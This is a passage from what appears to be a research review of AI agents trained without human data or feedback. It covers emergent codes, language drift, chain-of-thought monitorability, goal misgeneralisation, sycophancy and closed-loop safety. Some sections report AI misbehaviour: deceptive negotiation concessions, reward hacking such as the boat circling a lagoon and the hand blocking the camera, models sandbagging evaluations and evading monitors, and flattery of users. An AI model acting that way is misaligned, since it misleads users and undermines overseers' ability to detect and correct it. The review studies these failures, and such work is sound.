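Later work kept the agents close to human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a KL penalty to keep an agent's search close to a model trained to imitate human players. In Diplomacy, the resulting agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model but was much stronger. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of its agent both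 averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games.

Starting from human games gave AlphaGo Master no lasting advantage in Go, but human data does seem to make agents stronger at Diplomacy, because they can learn from it what their potential allies are likely to do. However, the Diplomacy agent trained from scratch had learned by playing itself, so we can't tell from its difficulties how well a deliberately varied set of partners would have prepared it.

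### Whether diversity can replace human data

Training with varied partners largely replaced human data in Overcooked, but it worked less well in Hanabi. The 2025 Hanabi study included Any-Play, an agent whose training resembles fictitious co-play. Any-Play was among the best at playing with unrelated AI agents, but people gave it low ratings. Off-belief learning did better by avoiding conventions altogether. So human examples aren't strictly necessary in either game to produce a partner people like playing with. They might still produce a better one in Hanabi, but the study couldn't test this because the developers of the human-imitating agents had not released them.

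An agent trained without people can't learn which conventions people use just by training with more varied partners. If two conventions work equally well, the agent can't infer from the rules which one people have adopted. It can prepare for both when there are only a few possibilities, as in a kitchen where the cooks can circle in either direction. But ten independent choices between two conventions produce 1,024 combinations, and there are far more ways to assign meanings to a few hundred arbitrary words. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games might require an unrealistically large population of partners.

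An agent in that position has to get the missing information from people. It could learn from human examples beforehand, or start in data isolation and learn people's conventions by working with them, as Silver and Sutton's agents might. The second option depends on people's patience. In the 2021 Hanabi study, one participant gave the other-play agent several hints that it failed to act on, and commented, "I don't know what the point is." Some participants gave up on working with it as a team. That agent could not have learned from further hints, but an agent that can learn from people loses the information it needs to improve if they give up on it.

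## Whether machine language and reasoning stay readable

The Hanabi agents gave private meanings to a small, fixed set of hints. Agents that can write any message have far more room to do this, and their supervisors need to know what the messages mean. Researchers have therefore asked whether language stays understandable when training rewards only success at a task. They began with agents that had no language, then studied agents that had learned from human conversation and, more recently, models that write out their reasoning.

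### Codes that agents invent

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studied two agents that had neither human text to learn from (data isolation) nor human feedback (feedback isolation). The agents played a guessing game with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. One agent saw an object and answered questions about it. The other couldn't see the object but knew which two properties it had to name. It sent a symbol and received one in reply, then did the same again before guessing. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and the reward depended only on whether the guess was right.

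The researchers were looking for a compositional code, in which each symbol has its own meaning and keeps it when combined with others, as "blue" and "triangle" do in English. In the first version of the game, both agents had 64 symbols. The answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols as names for whole objects, with at least two names for a filled red triangle.

In the second version, the asking agent had three symbols and the answering agent had twelve, exactly enough for one symbol per property and one per value, but the agents didn't use them that way. The asking agent used its first symbol to indicate which pair of properties it wanted, and its second had no consistent meaning. The two answers together identified one of the 16 possible combinations of values, so an answer symbol had no fixed meaning of its own.

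A compositional code appeared only in the third version, where the answering agent had just four symbols and the researchers erased its memory after each round. The agent could no longer tell the two rounds apart, so a symbol had to mean the same thing in both. For example, when the question was about colour, symbol 1 always meant blue.

All three codes worked almost perfectly on the objects used in training. On new objects, the agents named both properties correctly 25.6% of the time with the first code, 38.5% with the second and 74.4% with the third. The test used only about 13 objects, but the differences are large. They also make sense, because a compositional code can describe a new object with familiar symbols, while a list of code names has no entry for it.

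The compositional code would have earned full reward in every version of the game, but the reward did not favor it over other codes that worked equally well. A high score is therefore no evidence that people could read the agents' code. Other researchers had reported that human-readable languages emerged in similar games. Kottur and colleagues point out that the most closely related of these studies had also restricted what an agent could remember.

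Such restrictions probably could not keep a more capable system readable. The third code was simple enough to write down as a short dictionary, so the researchers could predict how the agents would discuss a new object. But few useful systems could work with only four symbols and no memory of the previous question.

### Agents that drift from human language

An alternative is to start with human language. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people negotiated over how to divide some books, hats and balls. Neither person knew what the items were worth to the other. The researchers trained a network to imitate these conversations, then used reinforcement learning to improve its score when negotiating with another copy. No person judged its messages during this second stage, so it involved feedback isolation, but not data isolation,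 because the network had already learned from human conversations.

When both copies of the agent learned from the reward, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore froze one copy as a stand-in for a human negotiator and added a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The resulting agent could still negotiate with people, few of whom seemed to realise they were talking to a machine.

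The press told this story very differently. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, recalls headlines claiming that Facebook had shut down its robots after they invented their own language. One bot would write "i i can i i i everything else", which Kahn translates as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. But the researchers hadn't shut anything down in alarm. They wanted agents that could bargain with people, for which a private language was useless, so they changed the training and carried on. (Kahn thinks that recent posts about secret languages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have a different cause, because the models writing them were no longer learning.)

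The agents that kept to English also showed that readable messages can mislead. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent asked for an item that was worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as if making a concession. In one conversation, an agent that valued only the hats first asked for the books as well, then agreed to take just the hats, which gave it the maximum score. A supervisor could have understood every word and still misjudged which items the agent valued. The human negotiators in the training data had generally been honest, but the agent's reward depended only on the final deal.

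In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) found a precise way to measure drift. They used human translations to train one agent to translate French into English and another to translate English into German. They then connected the two and trained them together, rewarding the first agent according to how well the second could produce the correct German. The reward did not require the message between them to remain English.

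The table gives their results in BLEU, a score that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Higher is better.

| Training after the two agents were connected | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, with the task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with an added reward for matching a photograph | 14.20 | 26.23 |
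| Both learn, with an added reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with both added rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German improved by about eight points while the English lost more than half its score. When only the second agent learned, the English did not drift and the German still improved by about six points. Letting the first agent change its English added only about two more.

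The drifted messages were often repetitive nonsense, but some changes were harder to spot. In one run, the first agent used the word "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where a human translator had written "child". None of the training data used the word that way. The second agent had learned to translate "punk" into the German word for "child", so the system still worked, but its English misled readers.

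Lee and colleagues tried to prevent drift by adding two terms to the reward:

R = log p(G|E) + β₁·log p(E) + β₂·log p(I|E)

Here E is the English message, G is the correct German and I is a photograph of the scene the sentence describes. The first term is the task reward. The second comes from a language model trained on ordinary English and is larger when the message is more plausible as English. It serves a similar purpose to the KL penalty. The third comes from a model that matches captions to pictures and is larger when the message fits the photograph better. β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

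The term for plausible English restored fluency better than meaning. Agents trained with it but without photographs wrote slightly more plausible English than agents trained with both, but their messages were further from the human translations. In an example the researchers invented, the message "democracy is a political system" stands for two elephants and a lion, and a fluency check would accept it. Tying messages to pictures makes such a code harder to sustain, and the researchers saw no substitutions like "punk" in the agents trained with both.

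The choice of human text also mattered. When the language model had learned from photo captions instead of encyclopedia articles, the English score was 25.05 without photographs and 26.24 with them, nearly as good as before the agents were connected. The German also improved, so keeping the English readable did not make the German worse in this experiment. However, the method requires something outside the conversation to check each message against, and a step in a mathematical argument can't be photographed.

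### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successor

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as it works towards an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero to reason, starting from a model pretrained mostly on Chinese and English text. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared in the designated place, but not on the reasoning's content. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, with more checking and more attempts at alternative solutions. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English.

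R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from diverging from a reference model. The penalty was weak (β = 0.001), and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty could therefore discourage sudden changes, but it did not limit how far the model could eventually move from human text.

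DeepSeek addressed the readability problem in its next model, R1. The researchers collected examples of R1-Zero's reasoning that were readable and led to correct answers. People rewrote some in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of these examples, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. Guo and colleagues report that this reward slightly reduced performance, but that they kept it because people preferred the more readable text.

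The scores can't show how much accuracy was lost through the whole readability effort, because the researchers changed several things between R1-Zero and R1. Training on the rewritten examples cut the AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples. Further training raised it to 74.0% and eventually to 79.8%. R1 was also much better than R1-Zero at competitive programming. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

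The language reward also checks very little. It only counts words in the target language, so a model that wrote "punk" when it meant "child" would still receive the full reward. Some of R1's apparent openness is a matter of style too. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid personal pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek found that users like reasoning that resembles a person's thoughts. The researchers warn that this may lead people to trust the model too much, and say that the vivid style mainly reflects their design choices.

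A later stage of R1's training may have made its reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. DeepSeek rewarded the model for harmlessness in both its chain of thought and its answer. This discourages harmful reasoning, but it also rewards reasoning that only looks harmless. Byrnes similarly argued that training a system against a detector would teach it to hide its thoughts.

### Reward, pretraining and brevity

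The evidence is strongest for reward as a cause of drift. In the translation experiment, the English deteriorated when the first agent learned from the task reward but stayed the same when that agent was frozen. A reward can cause this without favouring a private code, because if English and another code bring the same reward, nothing corrects accidental changes. The reward may also have pushed the agents somewhat away from English. The first agent used the most common English words much less often, and Lee and colleagues suggest that these words did little to help its partner tell sentences apart.

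Pretraining on human text affects where a model's language starts and how it drifts. Kottur's agents invented meanings for numbered symbols, whereas R1-Zero mixed two human languages, and enough of its reasoning remained readable for DeepSeek to build R1's examples from it. But pretraining did not keep the negotiators, the translators or R1-Zero in ordinary language once they were trained with a task reward. None of these researchers trained the same system on the same task with and without human text, so we don't know how much drift pretraining prevented.

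Pressure to be brief only partly explains why machine language becomes hard to read. Kahn says the Facebook bots adopted their code because it was the most efficient way to negotiate. But the first translation agent had no incentive to stop writing and kept repeating itself, so the researchers had to cap the length of its messages. R1-Zero's reasoning also got longer as it became harder to read. Brevity could matter more in future, because long chains of thought take a lot of computing power and DeepSeek's researchers want R1 to stop overthinking easy questions. A developer who rewarded shorter reasoning would encourage a model to drop words that only a human reader needs.

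The reasoning of a system trained without any human text would be harder to keep readable than R1-Zero's. Like Kottur's agents, the system would start with no English, and its designers would have to give up strict data isolation to repair its language with rewritten examples. If it never had to communicate with people, it might not produce any text for them to read.

### Readable reasoning that reveals less

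Researchers want to read chains of thought mainly to catch models that intend to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The opportunity exists because current models reason in human language. Developers could lose it by changing what they reward, or by adopting designs that let a model reason in its internal numbers instead of words.

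*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using another language model to rate a chain of thought on two properties it needs to be useful. These are legibility, meaning that a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning that the text includes all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. R1-Zero had a problem with legibility. A model that wrote clear sentences but left out the real reason for its answer would fail on coverage.

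There is some reason to expect a model's chain of thought to cover its reasoning well on hard tasks. According to earlier work cited in the paper, a model needs its chain of thought to solve a sufficiently difficult problem, as a person may need paper for long division, so it has to reveal at least some of its reasoning. On an easier problem, the model can work out the answer internally, and what it writes need not reflect its reasoning.

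OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes monitorability as the extent to which the model's chain of thought contains evidence of its misbehaviour. The card, as quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models and lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

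OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its own chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning. This fits the idea that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

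These results concern what Astra leaves out, so a reward for consistent English would not fix the problem. They show that a model can start from human language and still become harder to monitor. They are not evidence about data isolation, because OpenAI pretrained Astra. OpenAI's overview does not identify a cause, and the company is still investigating.

OpenAI also says Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is reassuring if the monitors detected misbehaviour equally well in both models. But if they relied partly on reading the chain of thought, less revealing reasoning could account for some of the drop in flags.

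Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more work before writing each word. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. If models can do more of their reasoning internally, they will be able to solve harder problems without writing the steps down, and OpenAI's reassurance about difficult tasks will apply to fewer tasks.

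## Goals that emerged when no person was giving feedback

People hope to catch unintended goals by reading a model's reasoning. These goals can arise in several ways, and human feedback would prevent some of them more easily than others.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that leads to the same behaviour during training. When circumstances change, it competently pursues that other goal and earns a low reward. In specification gaming, the reward is flawed, and the system earns a high reward by exploiting the flaw. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference in reward to distinguish the two.

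Agents that train together can also develop social dispositions, such as aggression or a habit of cooperating. This can happen without any error in the reward or in what the agents learned, because attacking a rival may increase an agent's reward.

Most of the evidence comes from agents that started from random parameters and learned from an automatic reward, with neither human data nor human feedback. Their behaviour shows which goals can emerge without people. To show that a lack of human feedback caused a particular goal, researchers would also have to train similar agents with that feedback, and they have rarely done so.

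### Gaming the score and the simulator

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders. One concerns CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Researchers rewarded an agent with the game's score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where three of them kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored about 20% more than human players on average.

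In exercises based on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of these units can regenerate their shields, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying them.

Human feedback during training seems an obvious remedy, because anyone who watched these agents play would have objected. People can also correct a system between training runs, as the StarCraft researchers did when they watched their agents and changed the exercise. This works only if people can recognise the exploit and have the resources to train again.

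Sometimes the reward is reasonable and the problem lies in the simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of the seekers' sight and lost 1 point if any of them was visible. Seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

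After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area before building. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

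The researchers wrote the reward and designed the world, but they did not foresee the strategies that another 270 million games would produce. These strategies were easy to understand once they appeared, so the main difficulty was predicting them.

Baker and colleagues compared their agents with agents rewarded for exploring, and found that competition led to skills more relevant to people. They did not compare them with agents trained on human feedback, so we can't tell whether a human judge would have prevented box surfing. A judge might even have encouraged it, since whether it counts as cheating or ingenuity depends on what the designers wanted. Baker and colleagues had hoped for strategies that people might try, but the reward did not distinguish those from exploits.

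Simulator errors matter for proposals to develop agents in contact isolation, because the outside world can't correct what an agent learns there. In another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game *Doom*. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. These movements worked only because the imitation was inaccurate, so an agent that relied on them would fail in the real game.

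An AI system that replaces a human judge can find ways to earn reward without doing its intended job. In PAIRED, a training method, one system sets challenges for two agents and is rewarded for the gap between their scores. This should encourage it to find tasks that are difficult for one agent but possible for the other. When researchers tried the method on a simulated robotics task, the challenger apparently learned to tell the agents apart. It pushed harder against one and made the task easier for the other, which widened the gap without producing useful challenges. The researchers did not fully establish how it recognised them.

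### Feedback throughout training, or only at the start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) provides the most direct test of continuing feedback. Its method aims to train agents on human judgement without asking a person to score every action. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A separate network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that explain these choices, and the agent trains on those rewards. People therefore have to judge less than 1% of what the agent does.

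The predictor estimates the chance that a person will prefer the first clip as

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips. If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%. If the first is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the predictor until its estimates fit people's actual choices as well as possible.

Training on comparisons can teach behaviour that nobody has a formula for. Researchers trained a simulated robot to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

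They then tested whether the timing of the feedback mattered. Normally, the predictor kept learning from new clips of the agent's latest behaviour, so it could improve as the agent did. In one variation, the predictor learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, and the agents performed poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

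An agent plays badly at first, so clips from that period contain little information about good play. A reward predictor trained on people's judgments of those clips captures only part of the real objective, and the agent reaches situations that nobody has judged as it improves. Maximizing the incomplete reward can then produce behaviour that makes no sense as a way of winning. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally needs to continue while the agent learns.

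For this comparison, the researchers replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true reward and always preferred the clip that had earned more of it. This removed human error, so the experiment shows the value of keeping feedback up to date, but not how well real people would provide it. The experiment was also fairly small, with three runs per result in the video games and five in the robotics tasks.

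Both versions received some feedback, but Christiano and colleagues also trained agents directly on the true reward, without any comparisons. In the video games, these agents usually did about as well as those trained on human judgement, or better. One exception was the racing game Enduro, where people gave agents credit for getting closer to the car ahead, which helped them learn to overtake. In Q*bert, by contrast, agents trained on human feedback failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

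Training without human feedback therefore did little harm when the agent had an exact reward, as AlphaGo Zero did. The Pong agents went wrong because they kept optimizing an approximate reward that nobody was correcting. A developer who collected human judgements about a vaguer goal, then trained a system on them without further feedback, would face much the same problem. Silver and Sutton's plan to keep adjusting an agent's reward according to its users' satisfaction is more promising in this respect.

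### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

In Langosco and colleagues' main experiment, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform game in which it starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so a person watching would have seen little to correct. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but was using them to move right rather than to get the coin.

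A success rate can overstate how often an agent is trying to get the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin's position was random. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often one would pick up the coin in passing, got it 55.50% of the time. The small difference could be because the trained agent was better at staying alive.

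Looking inside the agent could also have misled people about its goal. Langosco and colleagues' agent had one component that chose actions and another, called the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got that far. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected the agent to stop before the wall.

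In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Seeking the colour or the shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the designers could not have worked out the agent's preference from the reward alone.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to its reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying.

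More varied training reduced these errors without any human feedback. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* also reports success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any reward information from them.

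None of these results includes a comparison with human feedback, and there is good reason to doubt that ordinary feedback would have helped. When the coin is always at the end, people who want the agent to get the coin will approve of the same behaviour as people who want it to reach the end. To tell these goals apart, someone has to notice the ambiguity and create a situation where they conflict. Either human feedback or the original reward could then correct the agent.

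An agent trained on data from people playing similar games might have expected coins to be valuable, and so been more likely to pursue the coin than the wall. The researchers did not test this. Such data would not have settled every ambiguity, since people who learned to look for a yellow line might also disagree about whether to choose the gem.

### How agents treat each other

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied when self-interested agents become aggressive. In its Gathering game, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival gives the shooter time to collect apples alone.

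The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. Agents fired much more when apples were scarce or removals were long. When apples were plentiful, they had less reason to fire, because a single agent could not collect them all.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted a third. If both were nearby when it was caught, each earned a higher reward than for hunting alone. The agents cooperated more when the bonus for hunting together was larger or when they could claim it from further apart. Some agents met before setting out, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

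The incentives made these dispositions fairly predictable, but a simple table of payoffs would not have shown the effect of network size. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour was harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent could collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but had to aim to hit the rival. In Wolfpack, hunting together took more coordination than hunting alone. Greater ability therefore did not make agents more cooperative or more aggressive in general. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards cooperated less in both games.

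The learning method also affects how agents come to behave. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round of this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Agents that learned independently betrayed each other continually. Agents that accounted for how their actions would affect the other player's learning discovered tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and betrays only a player who has betrayed it. Agents using a later method, which also learned to influence their opponents, discovered a form of extortion, in which one player pressures the other into cooperating while taking a larger share for itself. Anticipating how others would respond could lead to either cooperation or exploitation, which fits Byrnes's view that understanding others does not by itself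 make an agent care about them.

We shouldn't read too much into words like "aggression", which Leibo and colleagues measured by how often an agent fired its beam. Their agents were small networks that treated each other as part of the environment and couldn't represent harm to another being, so their behaviour is little evidence of what a system with a detailed understanding of others would do. The researchers also didn't train any of the agents with human feedback. A person who penalized every hit would presumably have reduced the shooting, but so would an automatic penalty.

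These results show a risk in judging agents by their behaviour in a simulated society, as Cannell wants to do. The simulation's designers would decide how scarce resources were, and an agent might seem peaceful only because it had enough of everything. To check for this, they would have to test the same agents both when resources were plentiful and when they were scarce.

### What human judges reward by mistake

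Human feedback can also produce goals that people would reject. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. Even though people kept giving feedback during training, the robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined human comparisons with human demonstrations in nine games and also found some cases of specification gaming.

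The best-studied failure of this kind in language models is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. Another model's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively.

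To find out whether human judgement was partly responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for an Anthropic dataset. They had a language model label each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But people also tended to prefer more truthful replies, and no feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points.

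Developers usually train a preference model to imitate human choices, then use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It did better when the correction included an explanation, but for the most difficult misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time. People also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The misconceptions were someone else's, so the replies didn't flatter the people judging them. But these people were judging unfamiliar claims without access to the internet, and some of the false replies convinced them.

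Such mistakes can do more harm when a system searches hard for replies that will win approval. For the most difficult misconceptions, the researchers generated sets of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to flatter, and had the preference model choose the best. It chose a flattering reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth did so about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful reply. So in about half of the cases, the preference model chose a flattering reply when a truthful one was available.

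This evidence doesn't prove that human feedback was the main cause of flattery, because all five assistants had received it and there was no comparable assistant without it. When Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning, two forms of flattery increased, but flattery was already present at the start. They concluded that pretraining and imitation of sample answers probably contributed too. People flatter each other in writing, so a model trained on human text can learn to flatter before anyone rates its replies.

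More recent evidence suggests that feedback plays a narrower role in flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed three collections of human choices. On average, people chose replies that validated the user slightly more often, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. The paper concludes that human preferences reward flattery only in some situations. Still, flattery is not a trivial problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests in which models from seven families agreed an average of 63.7% of the time when a user simply stated a mistaken opinion. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering.

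A Go program trained only on the results of its games has nobody to flatter, so feedback isolation can remove that incentive. It does not remove the more general problem that a system may learn to earn high scores without doing the task, whether a person or a program does the scoring. The hand that blocked the camera and the boat that circled the lagoon both did this. Unlike a fixed scoring program, people can change what they reward when they notice a new kind of failure, but only if the failure is visible to them.

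Developers of language models often use both human judgement to teach good conduct and automatic rewards to teach skills such as programming. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can either increase or reduce the harmful behaviour that emerges in reinforcement learning, depending on how the environment is designed.

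## Language models that learn only from their own output

In closed-loop training, a language model learns from tasks, answers or judgements that it or its copies produced. Some researchers now have models write their own exercises and learn from solving them, for example. This training involves feedback isolation but only partial data isolation, because every model discussed here started from human text. Developers had also trained many of these models to refuse harmful requests before the loop began.

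Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that this good conduct cannot last. They claim that a society of AI agents cannot continuously improve itself, stay completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at once, which they call a trilemma. Byrnes reached a similar conclusion informally, through a thought experiment about language models sealed in a box, whereas Wang and colleagues offer a proof.

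### Safety as a distance and isolation as a chain

The proof starts with an ideal distribution, π*, which gives every possible text the probability it should have under human safety standards. Nobody can write this distribution down, so it serves only as a reference. Almost all of its probability lies on a set of safe texts. If P is the distribution of texts that the agents actually produce in a given round, its distance from π* is measured by the KL divergence D(π*‖P). This is the average log ratio of π* to P over texts drawn from π*, not P, so it is large when the agents rarely produce texts that are common under π*. If π* puts 99% of its probability on safe texts and P puts only 70% there, the divergence is at least 0.31 nats, however each distribution is spread within the safe and unsafe texts.

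This divergence can also grow when a system's replies become more repetitive but no more dangerous. A system that answered every request with the same polite refusal would do little damage, but its divergence would be infinite because it would give no probability to any other safe reply.

In each round, the agents generate a batch of texts, perhaps filter them by their own criteria, and train on what remains. Wang and colleagues call the system isolated if the human standard can influence its next state only through its current one. The rounds then form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the step before:

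π* → Θ₀ → Θ₁ → Θ₂ → …

Here Θ₀ is the state of all the agents at the start and Θ₁ is their state after one round. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I is mutual information, or how much the agents' state reveals about the standard. A photocopy of a photocopy obeys the same rule, since it can't recover detail that the first copy lost.

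The sign in the inequality is "less than or equal to", so information about safety cannot grow but could stay the same forever. Wang and colleagues describe the result as showing that this information inevitably decays, which does not follow. A system that learned mathematics without changing anything relevant to safety would satisfy the inequality and all three conditions of the supposed trilemma.

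Mutual information is also a poor predictor of how a system will behave. When a bug reversed the reward for GPT-2, the model used what it had learned about the raters to write text they disliked. A system that reliably did the opposite of what people wanted would be extremely unsafe, even though it would retain all its information about their wishes.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

To get an actual decline, Wang and colleagues add an argument about sampling. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it never appears in N samples is

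(1 − p)ᴺ

A behaviour with a probability of 0.001 per sample has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 1,000 samples, and one with a probability of 0.0001 has a 90% chance. If a behaviour is absent, training on those samples does nothing directly to maintain it.

That still doesn't mean that the behaviour becomes less likely, so the proof needs a further assumption. If neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears in the batch, its expected probability in the next round is at most

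(1 − η)·P(A) + r

where P(A) is its current probability, η is a number between 0 and 1, and r is a remainder. If η were 0.1 and the remainder negligible, a behaviour that was absent for 20 rounds in a row would fall to about 12% of its original probability. The decline in the proof comes from this assumption, which Wang and colleagues neither derive nor test. Training a neural network on one subject can change how it handles another, but the change could go in either direction. Their formal conclusion is also weaker than their headline claim. It says that isolated systems "typically" degrade once some safe behaviours have become rare enough.

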